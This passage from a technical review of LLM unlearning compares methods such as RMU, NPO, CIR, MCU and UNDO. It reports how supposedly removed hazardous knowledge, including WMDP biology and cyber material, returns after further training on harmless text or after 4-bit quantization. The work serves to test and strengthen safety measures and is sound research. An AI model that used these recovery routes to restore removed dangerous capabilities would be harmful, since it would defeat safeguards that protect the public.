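RepE caused forgetting fairly evenly across all formats, but it also cut the model's score on neighbouring facts by more than half. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point, so almost none of this damage would show up on a general test. SAGO and module-by-module projection preserved RWKU's neighbouring facts better than a plain weighted sum did, but far from completely.

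Rinberg and colleagues plotted damage against each Wikipedia topic's similarity to the WMDP target instead of reporting a single score. Under all eight methods, accuracy was lowest on topics close to the target and generally rose as similarity fell, but some loss remained on distant topics. The shape of the curve depended much more on the method than on the model, although they tested RMU on only two of their four model families.

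Some questions belong to both the set to forget and the set to retain. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model stripped of bioweapons knowledge should still answer whether Botox is suitable for migraine patients, since Botox is a botulinum toxin. Ronchetti's matched pairs of harmless and hazardous queries address the same overlap.

BLUR creates overlap artificially in two ways, one of which is to replace a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget text. This leaves the correct answer unchanged and should, if anything, make the question easier. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while accuracy for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by two points or less. RMU's drop agrees with the finding in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that one forget token can be enough to make such a model malfunction.

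BLUR's other test joins a forget question to an unrelated retain question. After gradient ascent on RWKU, overlap with the original model's answer to the retain question fell from 0.25 to 0.09 when the forget question came first. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retain, but they give no comparable score for the original model. Any model has less room to answer two questions than one and may phrase the second answer differently, so unlearning probably caused only part of the drop.

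### Do the two aims compete?

Protecting neighbours may weaken transfer to rewordings, because an edit may reach both through the same directions in activation space. It reaches neighbours through general directions that their activations share with the target's, such as those for sentence pattern and topic. Filtering out these directions protects the neighbours but may also keep the edit from reaching rewordings.

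However, every form of a fact may also share a direction that belongs to that fact alone. A small example shows when each view would be correct. An activation has three entries, which represent the sentence pattern, the topic and the particular fact, and the filter removes the first two. The table shows the size of the change for each text relative to the targeted sentence, assuming the output gradient is the same for all of them.

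| Text | Activation | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sentence | (3, 2, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Rewording | (0, 2, 1) | 36% | 100% |
| Translation | (0, 2, 0.2) | 30% | 20% |
| Neighbour | (3, 2, 0) | 93% | 0% |

The filter improves transfer to the rewording, which fully uses the fact's own direction, and weakens transfer to the translation, which hardly uses it. The two aims therefore conflict only for forms that share little with the target beyond its general content. The capital-city measurements resemble the unfiltered column, since the update for France overlapped more with the fact about Spain than with any translation.

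Within a single method, forgetting and damage tend to rise together. In RWKU, training all of the weights with NPO instead of a small adapter lowered the overall forget score from 69.7 to 26.2, and the neighbour score from 86.7 to 72.6. But different methods can forget equally and do different amounts of damage. Gradient ascent and a preference method that rewards invented answers both reached a forget score of 41.9, with neighbour scores of 79.0 and 55.2 respectively. Jin and colleagues also found that training only the early layers improved forgetting without harming neighbours. They suggest that this may change the meaning of the person's name, which appears in most wordings.

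CIR's results also support the reply, since its filter improved forgetting on multiple-choice questions after training on plain sentences, with little effect on MMLU. Lizzo and Heck's common subspace supports it for languages, because a direction can be common to every translation of a fact without being common to other facts. Neither experiment is conclusive, because CIR's test didn't include translations, and the TOFU utility score averages over so many subjects that damage to the closest neighbours could go unnoticed. A direct test would apply one edit with and without the filter, adjust both versions to the same forgetting on the trained wording, and then compare their effects on translations and neighbours.

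When a fact can be deduced from others, the conflict is logical, so no choice of directions can remove it. The developer has to either give up a fact about Jonas or accept that Ines's city can still be deduced.

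## Does the knowledge come back after further training?

A fact may still be in the weights even if no question, translation or deduction brings it out. The relearning test checks for this by training the edited model on other material and then asking about the fact again.

### Why recovery is evidence

Mutual information shows why recovery counts as evidence. Let $Y$ be a held-out answer, $T$ the facts used for further training and $U(\theta)$ the edited weights. The retrained model can't contain more information about $Y$ than the weights and the training facts do together, and that total splits into two parts:

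$$I(Y;\,U(\theta),T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;\,U(\theta)\mid T).$$

The first part is the information about the answer in the training facts. If it is zero, the retrained model can beat guessing only if the second part is positive, meaning the weights still contained information about the answer.

A control therefore has to show that the training facts don't teach the answers and that nobody could guess them. For invented facts, researchers can give the same training to a model that never knew them, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays. No such model exists for facts from pretraining, so they chose questions that reveal little about one another, which cut the WMDP biology and cyber questions from 3,260 to 785. Further training also gives any model practice with the question format, so their recovery rate compares the edited model with the original after both get the same training.

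### The 88% result

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts from pretraining were the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and the reduced WMDP set. They used plain sentences for the unlearning, and multiple-choice questions for the further training and the test. In each run, they trained the model further on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

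When unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scored 65% after the further training and the edited model scored 57%, the rate would be 88%, but the edited model would have 80% of the original's margin above chance. Most of the knowledge still returned. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, accuracy on the years remained high after further training.

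The researchers also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then hid them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and further training on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

For ordinary inserted birthdays, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35%, close to guessing, after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Further training did recover the birthdays in an earlier version of the dataset, where a few names appeared twice with different dates, but removing the duplicates reversed that finding.

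### Recovery from harmless text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that general public text could also restore forgotten material. The researchers removed WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B, trained the model further on general articles that didn't answer the test questions, and had GPT-4 grade its free-form answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.9. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.7 and NPO lowered it to 1.0, but the further training raised both scores above 5. Part of this gain may be restored fluency, since a model that produces gibberish will get better grades once it writes sentences again.

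Their experiment with first names avoids this problem. They trained a model to memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it forget the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" never appeared in this text, but its probability rose along with that of "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test when the pair appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests when it appeared three times, and in none when it appeared once. The forget loss had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them.

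Recovery also depended on how closely the new training data was related to the removed knowledge. Training on lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and training on gibberish did so in 9%. For RMU, further training restored multiple-choice answers, but the researchers couldn't restore sentence completions.

The BLUR benchmark paper later reported that training on text about a closely related topic restores the most knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) attributed much of this difference to unequal training. BLUR made one pass through each collection of text, so larger collections produced more updates. When each run had the same number of updates and was judged by its best score, related text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter task, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as related text.

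How readily a model recovered forgotten names depended more on the sentence form of the new training data than on its topic. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark, then trained it either on other questions about those authors or on questions asking for different authors' names. The second set restored the forgotten names more readily after all three unlearning methods tested, even though only the first set contained them. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing that precedes a name, so training that restored the phrasing also brought back the name.

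This suggests varying the wording of the forget set as a simple remedy. When Yoon and colleagues did so with gradient ascent, no names returned after 50 steps of unlearning, and the average score on retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16. A relearning test should also use the same question format for training and testing, as Deeb and Roger's does, because a test with mismatched formats could miss knowledge that is still there.

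### Which directions return?

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* follows individual directions through unlearning and relearning. It computes the principal components $v_k$ of the original model's MLP activations on forget text. With $h^0$, $h^u$ and $h^r$ for the activation before unlearning, after it and after relearning, it measures

$$\text{change}_k=\frac{|(h^u-h^0)\cdot v_k|}{\sum_j |(h^u-h^0)\cdot v_j|}, \qquad \text{recovery}_k=\frac{(h^u-h^r)\cdot v_k}{(h^u-h^0)\cdot v_k}.$$

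Suppose unlearning moves an activation from $(10,1)$ to $(4,0)$, and relearning then moves it to $(9.4,0.2)$. The first direction accounts for 86% of the change from unlearning and recovers 90% of its loss, while the second accounts for 14% and recovers only 20%.

Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern after gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and the MLP loss that CIR uses. The dominant components changed most, and their recovery often exceeded 90% in the main analysis. The difference in recovery is better evidence than the large share of change, because the recovery measure divides by how much each component changed. Activations were already larger along the dominant directions, so even halving every component would concentrate the measured change there.

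The paper derives the difference from a linear approximation in which

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If a dominant component has recovered by 86%, one with a twentieth of its variance has recovered by about 10%. By this formula the smaller component would catch up after 20 times as many steps. The paper argues that it wouldn't in practice, because minor components mostly carry details of individual examples, and the gradients from different examples cancel out.

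Its method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean direction and the top components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so changing these dominant directions during training does little to reduce that loss. The table gives per cent accuracy before and after relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a rival technique, trains the model towards weights at which small changes don't undo the forgetting.

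| Method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no relearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP loss | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP loss + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
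| MLP loss + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP loss + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
| MLP loss + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |

MCU helps little on its own, lowering accuracy after relearning by less than four points in five of the six comparisons. Most of the durability comes from CIR, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy by another three to nine points. Adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU on the cyber questions but worse on the other two sets. The test sets are also small. If the held-out fifth comes from the 203 cyber and 144 biology questions, one biology question is worth more than three points.

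The best evidence for the paper's explanation is an experiment that removed the same number of directions from the loss each time but varied which ones. On the cyber questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when the dominant directions were removed, 36.9% when the directions came from the middle of the ranking and 37.6% when they were random. Before relearning, the last two models scored about six points lower than the first, so weaker initial forgetting doesn't explain their higher accuracy afterward. In a separate comparison that matched initial accuracy at about 24%, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6%. It also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

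This is partly independent support for the view that edits to dominant directions are shallow. A different group measured the recovery directly, in more models and with an additional dataset, but it reused CIR's filtered questions and relearning test, and its best results depend on CIR. CIR also complicates this view, because its edits last even though they change activations mostly along dominant components.

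### Does removal require a fresh network?

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make the main case against editing a model's existing weights in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the first to imitate the second's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Such a close match is the ideal for methods that work on a model's outputs.

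A model that had known Korean was trained to imitate a model that knew only English. When both were then trained on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model picked up Korean about as slowly as that model did. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same result. The further training deliberately teaches the missing skill, so the evidence is the difference in speed. It shows that two models can give the same answers on every test while one of them still has much of the skill in its weights.

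Lee and colleagues therefore propose to unlearn first and then distil, which means training a fresh network to reproduce the edited model's predictions. The fresh network picks up the edited model's behaviour without the knowledge that remains in that model but does not show in its predictions. Distillation slowed relearning after gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. It worked less well when the edited model balanced forgetting and retention poorly, as the RMU model did in arithmetic.

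Training a fresh network is expensive, so their method UNDO only partly resets the edited weights $\theta$ before distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give $0.32+0.03=0.35$. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the forgetting more durable but require more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

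The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs between resistance to relearning and accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small amount of distillation, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

In the RepSelect paper, Sondej and colleagues instead attribute the failures of earlier methods to the directions those methods edit. Their results and CIR's are evidence against the general claim that edits to existing weights must be shallow. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim about edits that don't restrict which directions change. Training on outputs doesn't restrict them, and although the experiment also tested RMU, which edits activations, none of its methods filters the update.

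Neither side has shown that a quick edit removes knowledge completely. RepSelect's answer probability still rose after relearning, and neither RepSelect nor CIR was compared with a model that never knew the facts. A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes, while UNDO at full strength needs most of a pretraining run. But RepSelect targeted only a few hundred facts, and the Korean experiment targeted half of what the model had learned. A narrow edit might be enough for a list of facts but not for a broad skill.

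### Recovery by rounding

Companies often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning without further training. They tested gradient ascent and NPO with added retain losses on the MUSE articles and books. On average, the edited models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but had 83% of it after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

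Simple rounding replaces a weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

for $N$ bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.51. At 4 bits both values round to 0.5 and the edit disappears, but at 8 bits they round to different values. In general, if a change is a tenth of the step, about 90% of the weights that change by that amount will round to their original values.

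Simple rounding uses no text, so it can't teach a model anything. Recovery after rounding is therefore clearer evidence than recovery after relearning that the knowledge was still in the weights. The recovered facts had been inserted, so inserted facts aren't always hard to recover.

Later papers agree on the cause and try to make the edit large enough to survive rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) also attributes the problem to original and edited weights falling into the same interval. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes it to the small, spread-out updates that result from protecting retained knowledge, and uses low-rank adapters instead. In September, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposed moving the weights to a broad region where the forget loss stays low, so that rounding keeps them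 inside it. In several settings, forgetting was better after rounding than before.

Some edits survive rounding, as tests of KUDA and RepSelect showed, although Fang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding made KUDA's models lose some general ability. Further training may still undo an edit that survives rounding, because even a large edit can lie along directions that training quickly restores.

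### Why the headline numbers can't be ranked

The relearning studies differ in how much damage they allow, how long they train and what they measure.

| Study | Limit on damage from unlearning | Further training | Origin of the knowledge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | 5% of retained accuracy | 6 passes | Mostly pretraining; also inserted birthdays | Accuracy relative to the retrained original |
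| Sondej and Yang (CIR) | 0.1% rise in encyclopedia loss; 3% for rivals | 100 passes | Pretraining | Drop in accuracy |
| Sondej and colleagues (RepSelect) | KL divergence of 0.01 | 10 passes | Pretraining | Drop in answer probability |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Encyclopedia loss limit set separately for each method | 100 passes; 30 for years | Pretraining | Probability of the correct option |
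| Lee and colleagues, language test | Within 5% of the edited model's retained performance after distillation | 500 steps | The researchers' own pretraining | Speed compared with a model that never knew |

A pass over the data is also a different amount of training in each study, because the datasets differ in size. Sondej and Yang trained for more passes and allowed less damage than Deeb and Roger. Differences in recovery rates between the two studies may reflect these choices as much as the methods.

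The same model can appear to recover more or less knowledge depending on the measure. If the original model scores 60% after further training, the edited one scores 30% and guessing gives 25%, Deeb and Roger's formula gives a recovery rate of 50%. But the edited model is only 5 points above chance, a seventh of the original's 35-point margin. Ratios between methods are also unstable when the rival method's drop in score is small, as it is in CIR's comparison.

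The published results can mislead in similar ways. Deeb and Roger's formula gives a recovery rate of 88% for NPO and 23% for RepSelect when applied to RepSelect's biology results for Llama-3.1-8B. The match with Deeb and Roger's own 88% is a coincidence, because the two sets of results use different measures. RepSelect's results use the probability of the answer's words, which can fall almost to zero, while Deeb and Roger's use accuracy on four-choice questions, which normally stops falling at about 25%.

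Even within one study, ranking methods by accuracy regained can give the opposite order from ranking them by final accuracy. On the cyber questions, RMU with CIR and MCU regained 11.6 points during relearning, compared with 17.0 for the MLP loss with CIR, so it is more durable by the first measure. But the MLP loss with CIR started lower and finished at 37.2%, compared with 43.3% for RMU with CIR and MCU, so it left less of the knowledge in the model. Final accuracy is the better guide to how much knowledge remains in an edited model, as long as both models received the same training and suffered similar damage.

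None of the five studies in the table tested GRU, GU, FALCON or KUDA. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning had a relearning test, but the method had removed too little knowledge for the result to be informative. Whether projecting away from retained knowledge makes forgetting last is therefore largely untested.
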